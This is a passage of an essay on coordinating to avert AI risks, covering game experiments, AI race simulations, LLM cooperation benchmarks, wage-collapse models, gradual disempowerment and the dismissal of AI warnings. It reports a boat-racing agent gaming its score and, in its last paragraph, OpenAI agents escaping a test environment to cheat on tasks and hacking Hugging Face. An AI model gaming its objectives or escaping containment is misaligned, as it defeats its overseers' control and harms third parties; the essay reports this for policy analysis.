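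A newer experiment had less bleak results. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) again used groups of six playing ten rounds, with pledges. Nine of ten groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold was $120. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 42%. However, full safety was so expensive in this version that even a perfectly united group would have stopped at about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of disaster. The groups gave $101 on average, so they were cooperating almost fully, while purely selfish players would have given about $11. Perhaps they cooperated because they could see one another's contributions from round to round, although they gave less towards the end.

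Hurlstone and his co-authors also gave some groups a warning halfway through. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 didn't help. One that put it between $108 and $132 raised the average chance of escape to 61%, but with ten groups per version the improvement could be luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have taken $22 from each player instead of $20.

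### Experts playing the race

The students in these games needed no knowledge of AI, but most players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, know a good deal about it. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and can keep either secret. Most games had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

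Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only a few games in which the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, though they give no exact count. After such an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. No team in any game delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered almost all of them that choice. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader.

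When companies cooperated, it was usually because a government had nationalised them or partnered with them. Between states, the best results came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed treaties with strict verification. It also helped if each side promised to respect the other's autonomy, whoever finished first. Deals made in the last minutes tended to collapse, and some earlier ones collapsed after an American election changed the party in power.

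We can't infer from these games how often real governments would cooperate. The three facilitators created the game, ruled on what each move achieved, and later wrote the paper, largely from memory. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies outrun governments unless the governments act early, so the finding that companies outrun governments partly reflects their own assumption. A team that cheats on the last turn never faces the consequences. The refusals to delay are harder to dismiss, because many of these players took AI risk seriously in their work and still pressed on once they had a role and a way to win.

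### AI models in the same games

Decision makers now consult AI models, so the models' choices in such games matter too. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. Each model played against a copy of itself. Overall, the models chose what was best for both sides together 61% of the time. The figure was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in assurance games.

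Individual models differed widely from these averages. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Some models, such as GPT-5.2, cooperated less in assurance games, where cooperating makes more sense, than in prisoner's dilemmas (31% versus 59%). Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 85% of assurance games and 18% of prisoner's dilemmas. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. A minister's adviser could therefore get opposite recommendations by asking a different model, or by presenting the same dilemma as a table of numbers.

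Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommended a move to each side, raised the share of good choices by 31 percentage points across six models. But promises made crashes more common in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Exchanging messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and binding contracts raised it to 38%. Models often drove straight on when they predicted that the other side would swerve.

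Newer models don't necessarily adjust better to the risk of disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play Milinski's game, each in a group of six copies of itself. Four of them gave roughly an equal share of the target whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 100%, and four of the five gave money even when it was zero. When asked separately, three could mostly identify which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they kept giving the same amount. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but they reached it in only 11 of 30 games when one of the six was replaced by Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop giving in the last round. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's two failures at a known threshold, one defector could make a group fail if it had left no margin. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large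 numbers rather than the most capable ones, so their results may not hold for frontier models.

### From the laboratory to AI

Nobody knows how capable AI has to be before people lose control of it, so AI developers are closer to the players facing a range of 100 to 200 than to those who knew they needed 150. Developers also know less than the players facing the range, who knew that every threshold in it was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports that studies disagree on whether not knowing the odds makes cooperation even harder.

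But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, Barrett and Dannenberg's formula moves the line from about 16 chips to 158. Even the range of 100 to 200 then becomes an assurance game, because each expensive chip lowers its buyer's expected loss by €1.50. A disaster that killed everyone would be a far greater loss than any in these experiments. A developer may also have far more to lose by holding back, if it believes that the winner will dominate the world. Cooperation on AI is therefore possible even when the threshold is unknown, but each party has to believe that its own next step of restraint lowers its expected loss by more than it gives up by taking that step.

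Having fewer players makes this easier. Suppose the ten students formed two blocs of five, and each bloc decided together. At the widest range, a chip would be worth 20 cents to each of a bloc's five members, or €1 in total, which is exactly its price. Similarly, two governments that counted the danger to all their citizens would have more reason to hold back than ten companies that each counted only their own losses.

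AI developers are also unequal, and experiments suggest that unequal groups can still cooperate if the richer members commit to contributing more. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which software made three players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, those who had kept their money still gave much less. Many more groups succeeded when players could announce their contributions in advance, because the richer players offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

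No laboratory can make people fear for their lives or offer them control of the world economy, and students risking €40 may be more careless, or more generous, than a president or a chief executive. The students also had no reason to doubt the danger, because the experimenters had told them that falling short of the threshold could cost them money. A developer who thinks AI has no such threshold will see restraint only as a sacrifice, even if everyone else coordinates well.

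## How most people could lose the ability to earn a wage

Most people could lose the ability to earn a wage just because employers keep choosing the cheaper way to get work done. This could happen without any accident or any AI system disobeying its makers.

### The price of the machine

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour and an AI system can do the same work just as well for $2. Once one employer switches to AI, its competitors have to switch too or charge more. To stay in the trade, the bookkeeper would have to accept about $2 an hour, or a little more if some clients prefer a person. In practice, employers rarely cut pay that far, and minimum wages often forbid it, so she is more likely to lose her job. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) includes this resistance to pay cuts in a model of AI adoption. In the model, AI lowers the demand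 for labour in the short run, even where it only makes workers more productive, and unemployment can follow because wages don't fall to match.

The $2 limits what bookkeeping pays, but the bookkeeper can do other work. If she moves into care for the elderly, competition from other displaced workers lowers her pay, while greater demand for care in a richer economy raises it.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models when automation raises wages and when it lowers them. It divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs for each. As AI improves, machines can do more of these tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a restaurant with any number of robot cooks still needs somebody to serve the food. As long as people are scarce relative to the work only they can do, that work pays well, and every new machine makes it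 more valuable. But once there are more people than the remaining tasks need, some have to compete directly with machines, and everybody's wage drops to the machines' level.

Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation shrinks the list of human tasks and how quickly investment makes the remaining ones more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
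|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the tasks run out |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, wages collapse to nearly two-thirds below their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives. On the same illustrative figures, wages collapse in that case if machines take over more than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, because investment can't keep up.

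The outlook is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the business-as-usual scenario and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. But societies can reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

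### Why pay might not fall to nothing

The many other uses for computing power protect wages to some extent. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work but that computing power, though growing, stays limited. If replacing a nurse for an hour would tie up computing power worth $15, a nurse can earn up to $15 an hour. The economy keeps growing as companies add computers, but her wage stays under that ceiling. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, therefore falls towards zero.

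Some jobs may stay entirely human. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and live performance. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, including energy production and science, though people may do some of it too. It may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power earns more elsewhere. This gives workers weak protection, because the work stays human only as long as people do it for less than the computing power would cost. Restrepo also doubts that people would keep preferring human contact no matter how good AI became. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

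Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. His reasoning is that a small group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If their work were worth less than that outside the zone, an efficient economy would gain by moving them in. But the argument fails if the zone also needs land, energy or machinery, which it would have to buy in competition with AI companies. That probably explains much of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh. In their model, workers start out with machines that raise their pay, but later have to outbid owners who can run those machines without them. Even if total wages rise, Restrepo's model has a person's wage drop at once when their last marketable skill becomes replaceable.

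His figures suggest that computing power could stay scarce for some time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, four billion workers have 40,000 times the capacity of all the computers. However, a machine may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. In those jobs, the ceiling could already be low.

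### The case that work will persist

Machines have not yet caused the mass unemployment that people have feared for two centuries. The economist David Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), argued that a machine usually takes over part of a job and makes the rest more valuable. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the country had slightly more bank tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more of their time selling services. Workers also move into new kinds of job. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940, though they also found that new work had not always kept pace with displacement in the past four decades.

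New jobs help workers only if machines can't do them too. Korinek and Suh give the example of writing instructions for AI, which sounds new but consists of old tasks in a new order: deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and judging it. An AI that could do each of these tasks could also do jobs nobody has invented yet. Autor's history is good evidence about machines that do some of what people do, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do all of it. The main disagreement is over whether AI will become such a machine.

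The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that any change will be slow, because companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology. Factories took about forty years to do that for electricity. Naam's comparison fits this view, since the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI are much shorter than those in benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more people to earn their living by directing and checking AI systems. That seems plausible while the systems still make mistakes that people can catch. But an employer will pay for a supervisor only while supervision improves the result or the law requires it, and a competitor without one will have lower costs.

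### How firms can lose their own customers

Even employers could regret automating so fast, since the workers they replace are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms, each choosing how much of its work to automate. Every firm can foresee how layoffs will hurt sales.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI does her job for $30, so replacing her saves $70. New work or benefits make up $30 of her lost pay. She would have spent half of the other $70 on products from her employer's industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced her bears only $5 of this loss, and its six rivals bear the other $30.

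A firm therefore gains by automating any task that costs less than $65 to convert, but the seven firms' combined profits would be highest if they stopped at $35. Suppose the first tasks cost almost nothing to convert, and the cost per task rises by $1 with each further 1% of the work. The firms then automate 65% of their work instead of 35%. They still gain from automation, but only about a quarter as much as they could have, and more workers lose their jobs.

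Competition makes this worse, because a firm with more rivals bears less of the damage it does. A monopoly would bear all of the damage, so it would stop at the right point. Better AI also makes the problem worse. Each firm has the added hope of taking customers from its rivals by producing more, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

With only two firms, the extreme case is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose switching to automation is free, and displaced workers find no other income and had spent all their wages on the industry's products. The table shows each firm's daily gain or loss for each job it could automate, with firm A's first.

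| | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its workers | $0, $0 | −$50, +$20 |
| A automates | +$20, −$50 | −$30, −$30 |

Automating leaves A $20 better off whatever B does, so both firms automate and each loses $30. A promise to hold back would be hard to enforce because neither firm can see how far the other has automated. Falling wages reduce the incentive to replace people, but they don't solve the problem because they leave workers with less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the incentive.

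The size of the effect depends on what owners do with the money they save, and the basic model assumes that they spend none of it on the industry's products. In the seven-firm example, the externality disappears if owners spend half of the money on those products, but in the two-firm example it remains even if they spend all of it. The model covers one industry in one period, so it can't show how many displaced workers would find jobs elsewhere after a few years. It does show that employers' need for customers won't necessarily prevent mass layoffs, because no firm can protect its customers' incomes by itself.

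### Why a country may not slow down alone

A government could slow automation to protect its workers. Korinek and Suh find that this could benefit workers a great deal in an AGI scenario, but the economy would give up a growing share of output. If one country grew by 2% a year and an equally large rival by 18%, the rival's economy would be more than four times as large after ten years, and the rival could spend far more on weapons, research and influence abroad. Companies might also leave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax on automation in one country could push automated work to another.

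Governments will find it harder to coordinate on protecting wages than on preventing loss of control. A state that fears a runaway superintelligence has reason to hold back if its rival does. But when the threat is to wages, a state that automates while its rival holds back gets richer, so it has reason to automate unless it cares enough about its own workers' wages to give up that advantage. Governments that put growth or military strength first therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

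### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Losing wages could also cost people their political power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make this argument in different ways, but the main steps are these:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, taxpayers can leave and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
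2. AI comes to do most of this work more cheaply, including the work of officials, soldiers and police.
3. States then draw their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages, and no longer profit from having a healthy and educated population.
4. People with no work to withhold find it harder to defend their rights, while those who own AI can use their wealth to shape the law.
5. A state that goes on spending heavily on its people risks falling behind one that doesn't.
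6. Each of these changes weakens the people who might have reversed it, until they have almost no influence over what happens to them.

This would be a form of passive loss of control that could happen without anyone wanting it. It also undermines the hope that demand for human service will save jobs. Parents may want human teachers, Drago and Laine write, but parents without wages and a state that gains nothing from education would be unlikely to pay for the schools.

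Some historical evidence supports the first step. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and once rulers depended on mass infantry, power spread and inequality fell. By the same reasoning, if AI replaced the infantry, power would concentrate again and inequality would rise.

The third step relies on a comparison with countries that live off oil or minerals. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Ordinary people have often fared badly in countries with such wealth, because rulers who get their money from oil have less reason to build schools. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year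 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

Those two countries show that resource wealth doesn't determine how a state treats its people. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik 2009) finds that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but Torvik thinks the differences between them are more interesting than the average. Norway and Botswana prospered while Nigeria and Venezuela did not. Norway has combined high growth with low inequality (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2011), and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* cites several studies suggesting that democracies manage such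 wealth more prudently, but cautions that weaknesses in many of the studies make it hard to draw conclusions from them.

Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and that few countries are as well governed. This is a fair warning to dictatorships, but it is partly good news for established democracies, which would already have their institutions in place when AI arrived. Their stronger reply is that AI would replace workers, police and soldiers, which Norway's oil has never done. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but no democracy has yet had to last while needing almost nothing from its citizens. Oman's rulers spent on their people partly to prevent revolt, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less reason to fear one.

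Other critics dispute the fourth step. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI systems, argues that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this, since they do little paid work but still have great influence over elections. But they live in states that depend on other people's work, so their influence doesn't show how a whole population without work would fare. Votes would be people's best protection, and would be most useful if people acted while they still had economic power.

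Some critics also doubt the order of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like these for assuming that AI keeps progressing while people lose power. Unrest in cities or customers without money might well slow the building of data centres. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* made nearly the opposite objection, that companies racing ahead would build a superintelligence they couldn't control before jobs became the main problem. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires a period when AI can replace most workers but its owners can still control it. No one knows how long that period would last. If it were only a year or two, people would lose their jobs long before most institutions had time to change.

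### The labour market so far

At the end of 2026, most people who want a job still have one, and most households still live mainly on wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale their model describes, and they present the layoff trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

Some companies have cut jobs and given AI as the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI named as a main cause in over half the cases. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff, and in February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. These numbers are small compared with the more than one million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. They are also based on companies' own explanations, and a chief executive may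 prefer to credit AI rather than admit to weak sales or too much hiring. However, the figures exclude jobs that companies never advertise because AI is doing the work.

Unfilled openings would hurt young people first. Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies would stop hiring juniors before they fired anyone senior. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published later that year by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at technology companies can't easily explain the result. Other causes that affect only beginners in these jobs, such as a change in how companies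 train people, are harder to rule out.

Many other studies find no clear fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI. Meng and Chen (2026) ask how much job loss these results rule out. Their benchmark is the loss that would occur if employers cut jobs in proportion to the time workers say AI saves them. If workers in an occupation say AI saves them 3% of their hours, the benchmark is a 3% fall in employment, which a study with a margin of error of five percentage points couldn't distinguish from no change. A study that finds no clear effect can therefore rule out a collapse in exposed jobs but not a loss of a few per cent.

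Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can also understate the damage, because displaced office workers may move into shops and warehouses and push down pay there. National figures would pick up some of this, but they have weaknesses too. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. A slight fall in the labour share would not necessarily signal a collapse, since one occurs even in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

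Current figures are even less useful for predicting the next ten years. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, so several years of healthy pay would be consistent with both that scenario and business as usual. Clearer signs of trouble would be wages falling across many occupations while output grows quickly or, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest, profits shrinking in the industries that are replacing their workers.

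## How warnings about AI come to be treated as scare tactics

Companies and governments can work together to prevent these outcomes only if people can raise them and get an answer. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone, escape human control or put most people out of work may be called an alarmist, a "doomer" or a salesman without anyone addressing whether they are right. This response has become a social norm, in that people expect it and may watch what they say to avoid it.

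Disagreement alone doesn't count as an example of the norm. A simple test is whether a reply would still weaken the claim if somebody else had made it. "Productive companies hire more people" passes because it is an objection to any forecast of mass unemployment, while "He wants to impress investors" is an objection only to the person. Motives can be a fair reason to trust a warning less, as the next section discusses, but they can't show that it is false.

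### Judging the speaker

In June 2023, a month after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google to speak freely, the researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of an existential threat a diversion by people investing heavily in AI. An editorial in *Nature* that year argued that such talk attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets technology executives dominate the debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) see no evidence that talk of extinction attracted the investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Other academic critics have addressed whether the threat is real. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024, though she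 too thought that talk of it drew attention away from more important problems.

Warnings about jobs get similar treatment. In May 2025 Amodei said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Two days later, CNN (2025) called him "a salesman" with an interest in making his product seem scary. But the same article also raised an objection that is serious whoever made the forecast. It quoted an economist who said the forecast implied a 30% jump in labour productivity, when the spread of computers had brought only 2% to 3%.

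Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also both disputed the warnings and questioned the motives behind them. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Nolan (2025) reports that Huang argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive, but also said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic answered that Amodei had never said this and wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. By May 2026, Huang was saying that chief executives who issue such warnings adopt "a God complex" (Fortune, 2026). AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips more slowly if they slowed development, so Huang's critics could judge him by his interests too.

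In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), in which he said he was "deeply afraid". He explained that years earlier, he and Amodei had watched an AI agent in a boat-racing game repeatedly drive in circles and set itself on fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought newer models, which were already writing some of the code for their successors, could also pursue a goal that only resembles what people want. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025), meaning that it was using fear to bend regulation to suit its own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was hurting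 startups, but neither charge addressed what Clark had said about AI.

Trump went further on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put AI fears in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. His one policy argument was that limits would help China overtake the United States. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. This question fits poorly with the usual accusation that AI companies raise fears to make money, since they would be unlikely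 to profit from rules that could bankrupt them.

### Why worried people keep quiet

Accusations like these make it risky to speak. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, argued that Anthropic was suffering for its stance. The Pentagon has since tried to label the company a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, though other disputes may explain this better than its warnings do. Individuals can also face losses. According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, some AI company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. Most people who worry about AI don't have that much money at stake, but they may still fear looking foolish in front of colleagues.

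They can avoid that by censoring themselves or professing a view they don't hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of social pressure. This is hard to detect. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified to Congress in 2023, he instead listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman may have feared sounding absurd, but he can't have been very afraid of mentioning extinction, because he signed a public statement about that risk the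 same year.

Kuran explained why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone with a simple model in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose ten worried employees of an AI company will each speak publicly only after a certain number of colleagues have, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first employee speaks, but nobody follows, because the next two are each waiting for two others. If one of those two becomes slightly braver and needs only one colleague to go first, she speaks, the other joins her, and the rest follow one by one. An outsider hears one employee in the first case and ten in the second, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

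In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described the spiral of silence, a process that works in the opposite direction. People who sense that their view is losing ground keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the view look even weaker, so more of its supporters stop defending it. The effect seems to be real but small. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. Those studies were about public opinion in general, so any estimate of the effect's strength for AI would be a guess.

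### Waiting for someone else to react

Silence can mislead people even when nobody is afraid to speak. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not, often because they assume that anyone who looks calm is not worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed how this can happen in an emergency. They asked students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent and waited six minutes to see whether anybody would report it.

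| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 (10%) |

If each student in a group had acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who did not report it said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had tried to look calm while working out what was happening, and the others took that calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

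The smoke experiment tested only a few groups. Fischer and colleagues (2011) later combined many such experiments and found that bystanders hold each other back less when the danger is obvious. AI is closer to the ambiguous smoke than to an obvious fire, since experts can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. But the experiment is only an analogy, because the students had six minutes and no information, while people have argued about AI for years.

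Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that fire alarms are often false, so an alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. It is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge that people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that nothing would do this for AI. People would be able to find a harmless explanation for each new ability, and respected researchers would keep saying until very late that the danger was far away.

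### How much agreement stays hidden

Researchers have measured pluralistic ignorance about climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 66% to 80% supported major climate policies, while respondents guessed, on average, that 37% to 43% did. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries. In that survey, 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight climate change, but respondents guessed, on average, that 43% of people in their country would. Part of that gap may come from respondents overstating their own willingness to give, since they did not have to pay, but both surveys show people believing they are in a minority when they are not.

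Polls about AI mostly ask people for their own views, not for guesses about what others think. Worry was already widespread before the warnings of 2026. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A poll for the Future of Life Institute that month found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe.

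At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't mean worry had risen by 20 percentage points since the YouGov poll, because a person can be concerned about something they think unlikely. There was also wide support for action:

- 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.
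- 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.
- 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

The last result matters because even if most people worry about AI, most may not worry about loss of control. The worry also doesn't seem to change daily life much. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

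The closest thing to a test of hidden agreement about AI comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Its policy adviser, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and asked them to support a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. People had told the group that lawmakers would never back such strong wording, but one in three did. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* later reported more than 110 British supporters. Some lawmakers objected that technology executives were hyping AI to attract investors. García Martínez answered by pointing to scientists such as Hinton and to employees who had given up money to speak.

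The campaign reported these figures itself, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be more open to persuasion than those who don't. Pluralistic ignorance also explains only part of the result. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many were probably forming an opinion rather than revealing one. Still, the forecast that nobody would sign was badly wrong, and a campaigner who believed it would not have asked them.

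### Why private worry isn't enough

In the assurance game from the first section, a developer does best to pause only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause too. Suppose 69% of rivals would pause, but the developer estimates 43%, as people did in Andre and colleagues' climate survey. It then races, although it would have paused with an accurate estimate. If its rivals make the same mistake, they all race even though most would rather not.

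Developers could correct such mistakes by telling one another that they are worried. But warnings are much less informative if people treat them as a sales technique. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is worried enough to pause, and that worried rivals issue public warnings 80% of the time.

- If the developer thinks unworried rivals do so only 20% of the time, a warning raises its estimate from 40% to 73% (0.32 ÷ 0.44), which is enough to justify a pause.
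- If it thinks unworried rivals do so 70% of the time, because fear sells, the same warning raises its estimate only to 43% (0.32 ÷ 0.74), and it keeps racing.

So a company can be sincere and still fail to convince anyone. It would need to do something that an unworried company wouldn't do, such as something that costs it money.

Governments face a similar problem with their voters. García Martínez found that lawmakers are more likely to take up a subject when they see that the public cares about it, so a minister who thinks the public finds talk of extinction ridiculous has little reason to raise it. Knowing that others share the concern would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the AI companies think they are in one. But he describes them as unwilling to slow down without "some assurance" that rivals won't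 take advantage, which would fit an assurance game just as well.

### The change in 2026

By the summer of 2026, more people in the industry were willing to speak openly. Employees of competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so researchers who shared their worry could see the names of others who did. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment to cheat on their tasks and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but OpenAI had in effect lost control of its system for a time.

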